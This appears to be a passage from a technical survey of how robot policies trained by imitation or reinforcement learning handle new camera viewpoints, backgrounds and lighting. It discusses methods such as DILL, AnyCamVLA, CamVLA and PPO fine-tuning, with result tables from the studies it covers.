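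In the main experiment, the training cameras came from the same range as the test cameras, so the researchers then left out parts of that range and retrained. In both training runs, the extra term improved success for cameras further around the scene, further away or turned further than any in the training pairs. It reduced success for higher cameras, which were tested at 15° above the usual elevation after the pairs had included 8°. With the restricted range, the term also reduced success from the usual camera.

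A real-robot experiment used three cameras that filmed each demonstration at the same time. From those three positions, ordinary cloning succeeded in 80 of 90 trials and the policy with the extra term in 79. From three new positions, ordinary cloning succeeded in 48 trials and the policy with the extra term in 67. The largest gain, from 11 to 20 successes in 30 trials, came with a higher, steeper view. This seems to conflict with the simulation result for height, but the real camera was between two training cameras, not simply further out in one direction. Taking headphones off a stand remained hard from the new positions, with 14 successes in 30 trials, mostly because the gripper failed to line up with the thin band.

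### Separating the task from its appearance

Kim and colleagues' method, DILL, alters each clip in two ways and trains two encoders on the results. The task encoder learns to give both versions of a clip similar codes, while the appearance encoder learns to give similar codes to different clips that were altered in the same way. A penalty discourages the two encoders from representing the same information.

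During cloning, the policy also learns to predict the task encoder's code for the next few frames. Another penalty keeps information from the appearance encoder out of the policy's representation of the current image. The robot doesn't need either encoder after training.

To test whether this removes shortcuts, Kim and colleagues used a set-up from Xing and colleagues. They filmed five LIBERO tasks from the left and five others from the right, then swapped the viewpoints. The last column shows how often the policy carried out a task originally filmed from the current viewpoint instead of the instructed task.

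| Training | Success, original sides | Success, swapped sides | Followed the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Cloning with altered clips | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Altered clips, predicting ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

Adding altered clips to ordinary cloning barely improved performance on the swapped tasks, as the shortcut explanation predicts. The clips showed many viewpoints, but they came from other datasets, so side and task were still linked in the LIBERO recordings. Xing and colleagues had more success with generated images because theirs showed each task from the side missing in the recordings.

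DILL greatly reduced the shortcut even though the cues remained linked. This is consistent with de Haan and colleagues' point that demonstrations alone can't show which of two perfectly linked cues matters, because the researchers supplied the missing information when they decided which alterations should leave the task code unchanged. The version without future prediction did slightly better on the swapped tasks, so prediction was not what reduced the shortcut. Prediction mainly helped on the original tasks.

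Kim and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot arm, always filming demonstrations from the left when the instruction named a red target and from the right when it named a blue one. When they swapped the sides, ordinary cloning succeeded in 29.7% of trials and went for the wrong colour in 47.2%. DILL succeeded in 80.2% and never went for the wrong colour.

On LIBERO-Plus, DILL scored 70.0% with new backgrounds and 68.4% with new cameras, compared with 50.5% and 39.3% for ordinary cloning with the same altered clips. How DILL uses the clips therefore matters for both kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera scored 93.6% with new backgrounds but only 10.4% with new cameras, so the two changes seem to need different remedies here too.

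A policy can't simply ignore where the camera is. If the task code stays the same when the camera moves, it can't consist only of positions in the image, and probably has to describe where things are relative to each other or to the robot. Kim and colleagues also tried to identify the viewpoint, lighting or noise from the features that determine the action. A simple classifier was right 64.4% of the time with ordinary cloning and 25.4% with DILL, against 21.7% by chance. The policy might use the viewpoint in its earlier layers to locate objects and then discard it, but this test doesn't show whether it does.

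DILL's training included no LIBERO-Plus images, although it included new viewpoints and backgrounds of the same general kind. In a harder test, Kim and colleagues exposed a real robot to shadows, moving backgrounds and foreground clutter, none of which appeared in the altered clips used to train DILL. DILL succeeded in 82.0% of trials and ordinary cloning in 64.0%. The clips may account for part of this difference, because the ordinary policy had not trained on them.

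DILL can follow a familiar instruction when the camera views the scene from an unfamiliar side, but it usually fails when the instruction is reworded. Its success rate fell to 2.9% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera.

### Restoring the old view

Heo and colleagues' main method, AnyCamVLA, leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its input images. A view-synthesis network redraws the moved camera's images as the training camera would have shown the scene, and the policy acts on the redrawn images. The network produces about 27 pairs of images per second, faster than most VLAs choose actions.

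This correction is the most direct test of the geometric explanation. When the external camera was moved, the correction raised π0.5's average success from 69.9% to 94.5%, more than fine-tuning on extra views achieved. For the largest shifts, success rose from 45.0% to 92.5%. The correction also worked for the wrist camera on LIBERO-Long, raising success from 28.6% to 88.6%.

Restoring the view also removes anything unfamiliar in the image's appearance, so the result alone doesn't establish that geometry was the problem. Other ways of correcting the external view on LIBERO-Long help separate the two:

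| Correction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.0% |
| Warping the image as if the scene were flat | 31.7% |
| Reprojecting it with exact depth measurements | 81.1% |
| View-synthesis network, before tuning on simulated images | 33.2% |
| View-synthesis network, after tuning | 88.6% |

From the original viewpoint, π0.5 succeeded 92.4% of the time. Reprojection with depth recovered about three-quarters of the drop in success because it puts every visible point in the right place, even though it leaves gaps and visible flaws in the image. The flat warp performed worse than no correction. It is correct only at table height, so it misplaces anything that stands above the table. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from where things appear in the image, and a smaller part from how the image looks.

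On a real arm, Heo and colleagues replaced one of the policy's two external views with a view from a new position. Without correction, the policy usually brought the hand close to the object but failed to grasp or place it precisely, as expected from a wrong conversion. Correction restored its success rate to about the original level. They used the network without further tuning because it had been trained on images of real scenes.

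The network redraws the new camera's image from the old camera's viewpoint, so the method was not limited to camera positions in the policy's training data, which included no moved cameras. But the network needs the positions and optical properties of both cameras, and it can fail when the new view hides much of what the old one showed. The method doesn't help with a new background, because the new background also appears in the redrawn image.

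### Letting the policy find the camera

Someone who bumps into a camera rarely measures where it ends up. CamVLA, the model introduced in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, therefore estimates the camera's orientation itself from a single image. It predicts the hand's movement from the camera's point of view and converts this to the robot's coordinates:

movement in robot coordinates = R · movement in camera coordinates

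Here R is the estimated rotation between the two sets of coordinates. The model predicts a change in the hand's position, so the camera's position cancels out and an error in estimating it doesn't affect the movement.

An error in R does less lasting harm than a constant error in the object's position. Suppose the hand is 10 cm from a cup and R is wrong by 9.4°. A 10 cm movement in the slightly wrong direction leaves the hand about 1.6 cm from the cup. If the policy can observe the remaining gap, its next movement reduces it to about 0.3 cm. The policy in the earlier reaching example could not make this correction because it received a distance of zero while the hand was still off target.

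On the RLBench tasks with training cameras 15° apart, CamVLA raised π0's success at new angles from 33.2% to 51.4%. Giving it the true rotation raised success only to 52.3%, so its own estimate worked almost as well. Moving the calculation of R out of the network's general weights clearly helped, which supports the idea that a policy struggles to learn many conversions at once.

However, CamVLA still lost about 3 points at new angles, as ordinary π0 did, compared with its 54.4% average at the better neighbouring training angles. The pattern was similar on a real robot trained with five cameras and tested with three of them rotated around its base.

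| Policy | Training position | Rotated 5° | Rotated 10° | Rotated 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |

CamVLA did better than π0 at every angle, but it lost about 50 points between 0° and 15°, while π0 lost about 47. The method seems to help policies learn from several cameras more than it helps them handle a new one.

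Errors in estimating R explain only part of the remaining failures. When the simulated training cameras were 45° apart, CamVLA's success at new angles fell to 21.2%. Using the true rotation raised it only to 26.3%, about half the score with cameras 15° apart. The true rotation makes the conversion to robot coordinates exact, so the policy must have been choosing worse movements in the camera's own coordinates. The researchers attribute this to the changed view, which can hide the side of an object that the policy learned to recognize.

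## How does the failure differ when the agent learns by acting?

An agent that learns by acting can find out that a habit fails, but only in situations that its training environment contains. Its actions can lead to new arm positions and new mistakes, but they can't change the color of the wall or move an external camera. Online training therefore removes some shortcuts but leaves others.

### One shortcut, two kinds of training

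Suppose a robot must reach for an object on its left or its right. Camera A made all the recordings with the object on the left, and camera B made all those with the object on the right. A cloned policy that only identifies the camera, reaching left for A and right for B, reproduces every recorded action. If someone swaps the cameras, the policy reaches the wrong way every time.

Now let another agent learn by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for reaching the object and 0 for missing it. If the environment pairs cameras and objects at random, following the camera earns a reward in only half of the attempts, while following the object earns one every time. Let p be the share of attempts in which the agent follows the camera. Its average reward is

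0.5·p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p

The average reward is highest when p is zero, so training pushes the agent away from the camera rule. But if the environment keeps the pairing from the recordings, both rules always succeed, and the average reward is 1 for every p. The reward then doesn't favor relying on the object, so the agent can learn the same shortcut as the cloned policy.

Between these extremes, the pressure can be weak. If the pairing holds in 95% of attempts, the average reward is 1 − 0.05p, so an agent that always follows the camera loses only 5% of the maximum reward. It might keep that policy if the camera is much easier to recognize than the object.

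If the recordings had paired cameras and objects at random, a cloned policy would also have had to follow the object. The example therefore compares two sources of data as much as two ways of learning. Online training helps because the environment supplies combinations of camera and object that the recordings lack. Trying more actions, for example by practising for a month in the same laboratory, would not supply them, because in the model of Efroni and colleagues the agent's actions do not influence exogenous factors.

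The same reasoning gives a prediction for each way in which an irrelevant factor can behave during training:

| Irrelevant factor | Offline training | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | The loss leaves the response to a new value open | Reward leaves it open too |
| Varies independently of the task | The policy can learn to cope within the recorded range | The agent can learn to cope within the range it meets |
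| Linked to the action by the way people collected the data | The policy can learn a shortcut | Reward discourages the shortcut, unless the environment keeps the link |
| Linked to reward by the environment itself | The policy can learn a shortcut if the recordings show the link | The agent can learn the same shortcut |

On this account, learning by acting has a clear advantage only when the link comes from how the data were collected. Xing and colleagues showed that cloned policies learn such links between viewpoint and task, but they did not let the policies practise afterwards. The prediction that practice with viewpoints and tasks paired at random would break the link rests on the argument above, since no matched experiment supports it. The other predictions have more evidence.

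### Online agents also fail in new scenes

In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) tested agents that learned online from images. They took six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and varied the camera, the colours of objects and the background, replacing the plain sky with frames from real videos. The agents used SAC or QT-Opt, two reinforcement learning algorithms, and most versions also cropped the training images at random. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps.

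Agents trained only in the plain scene did badly when it changed. The best lost half their score when the camera could move up to 18° around and above the scene, roll by up to 18°, and stand at 0.9 to 1.3 times its usual distance. Mixing less than 10% of a video frame into the plain sky background had the same effect. Colours mattered less, and scores halved only when colours could change by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

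These agents seem to have been more sensitive to the background than to the camera, the reverse of the VLAs in LIBERO-Plus. The difference probably comes from the agents' lack of earlier training and from their tasks, rather than from online training. The agents had small networks that had not been trained on other pictures, so a plain sky was the only background they had seen. Their tasks also made camera changes easier to handle. In the walker and cheetah tasks, the camera turned to keep the body in view, and an agent that has to swing a leg needs its joint angles rather than the position of a cup relative to a robot's base.

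Stone and colleagues then trained agents with the changes present. The table shows how much of the plain-scene score remained for QT-Opt with random cropping. The mild setting used four videos and camera angles of up to 9°, and the medium setting used eight videos and angles of up to 18°. "Moving" means that the camera, colours and background also changed during an episode.

| Setting | Camera only | Colour only | Background only | Product of the three | All three together |
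|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, still | 88% | 92% | 60% | 48% | 39% |
| Mild, moving | 80% | 97% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Medium, still | 57% | 92% | 54% | 28% | 20% |
| Medium, moving | 52% | 91% | 83% | 39% | 13% |

Under medium camera changes, an agent trained on them kept 52% or 57% of its score, only slightly more than the half that agents kept without such training. Training with varied backgrounds helped much more, but the gain carried over only partly to new backgrounds. As Stone and colleagues added background videos to the training set, scores on the training videos fell, while scores on unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off.

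The three changes together did more harm than the product of their separate effects. Fei and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between backgrounds and cameras in a cloned VLA, so the effects can compound whether a policy is cloned or learned by acting. With moving changes of medium strength, the agents that learned by acting did barely better than agents whose camera faced away from the scene.

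Cloned policies may even cope better in some of these tasks. In DMC-VB, a cloned walker kept 98% of its plain-scene score with static distractors, and a cloned cheetah kept 57%. The QT-Opt agents kept 20% and 41%, respectively, in the mild, still setting. The comparison is loose, because the distractors differed and the demonstrators in DMC-VB had learned from the true state. The second difference may explain the result. The cloned policies copied demonstrators that could already walk, so they only had to learn to interpret the images, while the online agents had to learn both skills at once from reward alone.

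### A timer that tracks progress

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an online agent that learned to depend on something irrelevant. The agent played *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a video game in which the character runs through a level from left to right, and it earned rewards for moving forwards. The researchers trained it on 47 levels and tested it on 11 others.

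Maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's output highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change with progress through the level. The clouds slide backwards as the character runs forwards, and because a level unfolds the same way each time, the timer helps predict what comes next. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target reward in training.

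Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise. The gain was only about 10%, possibly because the agent kept using the clouds and textures, which were still visible.

The agent improved when the researchers removed the suspected cue, which is better evidence than the maps alone. The result also shows that an agent that learns by acting can still learn shortcuts. The agent received an accurate reward for every step it took, and the timer helped it earn that reward on the training levels.

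Reward can fail to separate such a cue from the useful ones for the same reason the cloning loss failed to in the linear example where the background predicted the action. If the reward is −(a − u)², where a is the agent's action and u is the correct one, raising the reward is the same as lowering the squared error in cloning. So an agent that sees only scenes where the two cues agree can learn the same shortcut.

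Song and colleagues proved more generally that, in a one-step linear control problem with random initial weights, gradient descent cannot remove the agent's dependence on features that change between levels, so the agent must do worse on new levels. They also simulated a longer problem in which the agent saw 100 useful numbers and 1,000 misleading ones by default. The gap between performance on training levels and new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of misleading ones, and adding more linear layers narrowed it. Extra linear layers do not let a policy compute anything new, so the strength of a shortcut also depends on how training moves through the possible weights.

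### The same tasks, with and without acting

The studies of online agents show that these agents fail too, but not whether cloned policies would have failed more. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) compared online reinforcement learning with cloning, offline reinforcement learning and sequence modelling, which treats a recording as a series of items to predict. These offline methods did worse than online reinforcement learning in new environments.

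Mediratta and colleagues report that the offline methods also did worse in the training environments, so their lower scores in new environments alone do not show a larger generalization gap. Among the offline methods, cloning did best when the training data came from several environments and the test used new ones. More varied data helped all the offline methods, but more data of the same kind did not. New environments can differ in more than appearance, so this comparison provides little evidence about changes to the background or camera in particular.

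*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison by training copies of OpenVLA to put a named object on a plate in simulation. One copy learned by cloning 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program. The other learned online with PPO, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, while limiting how much each update changes the policy. This second copy received a reward of 1 for placing the object and smaller rewards for grasping and holding it.

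The experiment is a fair test of learning by acting because both methods trained with the same 16 table appearances and 16 objects. The table gives success rates averaged over three random seeds, and the drop from familiar conditions in percentage points.

| Test | Cloning | PPO | Loss, cloning | Loss, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table appearance | 71.9% | 84.4% | 6.2 | 9.4 |
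| Strong texture over objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 32.8 | 22.4 |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 21.3 | 13.1 |
| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% | 44.2 | 14.1 |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 49.5 | 19.3 |

PPO had the higher success rate in every test, but with new tables its success rate fell slightly more than cloning's did. That difference is small compared with the variation between seeds. PPO's advantage was clear when the arm or the object started in a new place, or when the object moved halfway through. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method makes a policy more robust to visual changes than the variety in its training scenes does. Their results fit the prediction for factors that vary independently of the task.

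The PPO policy picked up the right object in 97.9% of attempts with new tables and 97.4% with familiar ones, so the additional failures with the new tables came later, while it was holding or placing the object.

Part of PPO's lead on the visual tests came from a weak cloning baseline. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison and found that cloning did better with only 2,000 demonstrations and early stopping. They also tried combining the two methods. The table shows average success rates for each group of tests. The visual tests cover new tables, textures and image noise, and the physical tests cover new positions, new starting poses and moved objects.

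| Training | Familiar | Visual changes | Physical changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 82% | 74% | 46% |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75% | 65% | 67% |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92% | 76% | 82% |
| PPO starting from the cloned policy, 1 million steps | 87% | 78% | 51% |
| PPO with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy, 1 million steps | 93% | 76% | 79% |

Apart from the PPO run that stopped after a million steps, all of these policies succeeded in 74% to 78% of the visual tests. Their success rates in the physical tests ranged from 46% to 82%. Whether a policy learned by cloning or by acting therefore greatly affected how it handled unfamiliar positions, but had almost no effect on how it handled unfamiliar appearances.

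Poyarkov and colleagues trained each policy with only one or two seeds, so small differences in the table mean little. The main pattern is much larger than that uncertainty and appears in both studies. But both used the same simulated task, and neither moved the camera.

### Practice with and without a moving camera

One of the ten VLAs in LIBERO-Plus, RIPT-VLA, was trained partly with reinforcement learning. Fei and colleagues describe it as a version of OpenVLA-OFT with an extra stage of online training, so comparing the two models gives a rough measure of how that stage affected robustness.

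| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| New camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| New background | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| New starting pose of the robot | 37.2% | 36.7% |

Practice did not improve performance with new cameras or backgrounds. The 1.4-point difference with new cameras, over 2,000 tasks, is about what chance would produce. If the practice took place in the usual LIBERO scenes, the table of predictions implies this result, since an agent can't learn to allow for camera movement if the camera never moves during practice.

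However, RIPT-VLA is a weak test of online training in general, because the model had little left to learn in those scenes. The method runs several attempts from the same starting situation and compares each result with the average of the others. If six of eight attempts succeed, a successful one scores 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29, and a failed one scores 0 − 6/7, or about −0.86. If all eight succeed, every score is zero, and the method discards the situation. A policy that succeeds 97% of the time would succeed in all eight attempts in roughly four-fifths of situations. This may also explain why practice did not help RIPT-VLA with new starting poses, while PPO helped a lot with them in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

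In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) did move the camera during practice. They started from a copy of π0.5 that had learned from about 16,000 demonstrations, then trained it with PPO while rotating the external camera by 0° to 20° in steps of 4°. The policy had no wrist camera. It succeeded in 71.0% of attempts within this range, 27.9% at 24° and 20.6% at 28°.

The fall just outside the range is striking, but 71.0% is an average over all the training angles, and the policy may already have been weaker at 20°. The experiment didn't include a cloned policy trained on the same angles, so we can't tell whether learning by acting made the fall larger or smaller. It does show that a policy can receive a million rewards within one range of angles without learning to work out where the camera is.

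Peng and colleagues argue that reward is a poor guide to which changes matter, because it scores the result of an action and does not identify what in the image was relevant. They therefore used the simulator to produce, for each moment in training, a second image in which only irrelevant things differed, and penalized the policy if its action probabilities changed. They also gave it a bonus for changing those probabilities when the target object had moved. With pairs of images from different cameras, success rose to 38.3% at 24° and 32.9% at 28°, while success within the training range stayed the same.

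Similar terms helped with appearance. In this experiment the second image had a different background and no distracting objects:

| Test of π0.5 | PPO | PPO with both terms |
|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 63.5% | 80.2% |
| New lighting | 28.5% | 51.7% |

New lighting did more harm, possibly because ordinary PPO training varied the table texture but not the lighting. The lighting changes could also have been more severe. In a separate comparison, most of the benefit came from the penalty, which alone raised the average over four kinds of change by 12.6 points, while the bonus alone raised it by 1.7.

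These gains support the argument that reward leaves out useful information, since the extra terms helped agents that already had a reward. The penalty resembles the consistency term that improved cloned policies when the camera moved. Both add information about which images call for the same action, which neither demonstrations nor rewards had supplied.

### What an agent learns from its own mistakes

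Unlike cloning, online reinforcement learning uses rewards and collects data in the situations that the agent's own mistakes create. An agent can also learn with only one of these features.

Offline reinforcement learning has rewards without new situations. Kumar and colleagues derived a limit on what this can achieve when all the data come from a perfect expert. If the total reward in a task is at most 1, the expected shortfall of any offline learner in the worst case is at least about

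|S|·H / N

where |S| is the number of states, H is the effective length of the task and N is the number of recorded steps. The limit applies to a learner that cannot generalize from one state to another.

The earlier example has a cup in 100 arrangements, an effective length of 20 steps and 100,000 recorded steps. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is 100 × 20 / 100,000, or 0.02. If the learner treats each of 50 wall appearances as a different situation, there are 5,000 states and the shortfall is 1, which means complete failure. An agent that acts can visit the missing arrangements of arm and cup by itself, but it can see the missing wall appearances only if somebody adds them to its surroundings.

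Ross and colleagues' DAgger method exposes the learner to new situations without using rewards. The learner controls the robot, an expert labels each situation the robot reaches with the correct action, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. In the balancing example, the demonstrations covered leans of up to 2 cm, and a policy that misjudged the lean by 1.5 cm let the pole drift out of that range and fall. If the expert's labels extended the corrections to 3 cm, the lean would settle at 2.1 cm and the pole would stay up.

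The labels have stopped the drift in this case, but the policy's estimate of the lean is still off by 1.5 cm. The labels can remove that error too if the camera has already moved when the expert gives them, because each correct action then goes with an image from the new position, and the policy can learn the new conversion. If the camera moves later, the policy has only learned to avoid drifting despite the error, and the remaining 1.5 cm would be too much for a grasp that needs an accuracy of 1 cm.

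Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that experience of mistakes matters. When a grasp failed or the object moved, their PPO policy tried again, while their cloned policy carried on as if nothing had happened. With an unfamiliar object, the cloned policy sometimes kept trying to grasp what it was already holding. During training, PPO had moved the arm through a wider range of positions and angles than the motion planner's demonstrations covered.

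Cloning stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations and did not catch up with PPO even with 64,000, presumably because the planner's demonstrations seldom or never included recovery from a failed grasp. But PPO changed both the data and the training signal, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. Training the same VLA with DAgger would separate the two effects, because it would add experience of mistakes while keeping the cloning loss.

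An agent that learns by acting does not always make mistakes it can learn from. When Poyarkov and colleagues let a fully cloned policy practise for a million steps, its success in the physical tests rose only from 46% to 51%. PPO that started from a model trained with much less cloning reached 67% in the same number of steps. They suggest that a policy that closely fits the demonstrations is harder to change by reward. It may also try fewer alternatives. In the example with two cameras, a policy that always reaches left for camera A gets no reward when the object is on the right, and because it never tries reaching right, it never receives the reward for doing so.
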